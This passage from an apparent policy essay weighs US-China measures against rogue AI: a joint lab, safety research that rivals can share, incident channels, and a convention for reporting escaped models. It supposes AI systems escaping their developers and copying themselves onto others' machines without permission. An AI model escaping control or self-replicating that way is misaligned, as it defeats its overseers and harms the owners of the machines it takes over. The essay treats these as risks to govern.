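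Open threats of sabotage would give each government another reason to blame its rival for a rogue AI's first attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that clear threats help prevent mistakes, but a threat to use covert cyberattacks cannot be very clear.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, compare the two countries' situation to Reagan's question about aliens and propose that they build advanced AI together. Their lab would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would produce one basic model and adapt it for each country, and each government would get roughly half the computing power for running it. Copying a model is nearly free, so neither side would lose anything by sharing. Neither country could trust a simple promise to share, because the other could keep a better model secret. Goldstein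 and Salib therefore want the lab to have so much money and talent that no secret project could match it.

If an AI escaped from this laboratory, neither government could blame the other for building it, and engineers from both would know how it worked. But both countries would run versions of the same model, so one hidden fault could affect both at once. The laboratory would also require the governments to start with the highest level of cooperation, sharing secrets and control, so the plan would work best between countries that already trusted each other and did not need it. Washington will not sell Beijing its best chips, and each side would probably keep a secret project as insurance.

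### Research that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues look for safety research that would give a rival little help. They judge two areas relatively safe. One is verification methods, such as ways to check how much computing power a company used to train a model. The other is shared procedures, including a common definition of an AI incident and rules about what to report to whom. Joint testing of models and shared computing facilities carry more risk. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

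The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could use the research to make their own models safer. This is plausible for methods that only make an AI easier to control, but some methods also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improved both safety and performance. An American official who feared another Westinghouse would want to examine each method separately.

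Published research would help most before an AI escapes. During an escape, Beijing would need facts about that particular AI, and the company that built it might regard those facts as its most valuable secrets.

### Reporting incidents

The incident channel is the proposal closest to existing, although War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that it has no means of verification or enforcement. It also depends on companies to report their failures, which no American federal law specifically requires, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several ministries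 and regulators and has no single specialised agency to assess a warning.

Before the September talks, Chinese state television set out two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. Washington would have to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and apply any rules to its own companies first. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is largely met, because Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 and American states are investigating OpenAI. It recommends starting with a narrow definition of a threat and widening it later. It would be sensible to start with AI that copies itself onto other people's machines without permission, because neither government gains a commercial advantage by tolerating it.

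Five months after Chernobyl, the United States, the Soviet Union and China were among the countries that signed a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It lists the details to report, including the time, place and likely cause. A similar agreement on AI could require states to report an escaped model's digital fingerprint, the software flaws it exploits and the network addresses where it has appeared. The two governments could also agree on who may order a shutdown in each country, and rehearse one together at a few unimportant data centres.
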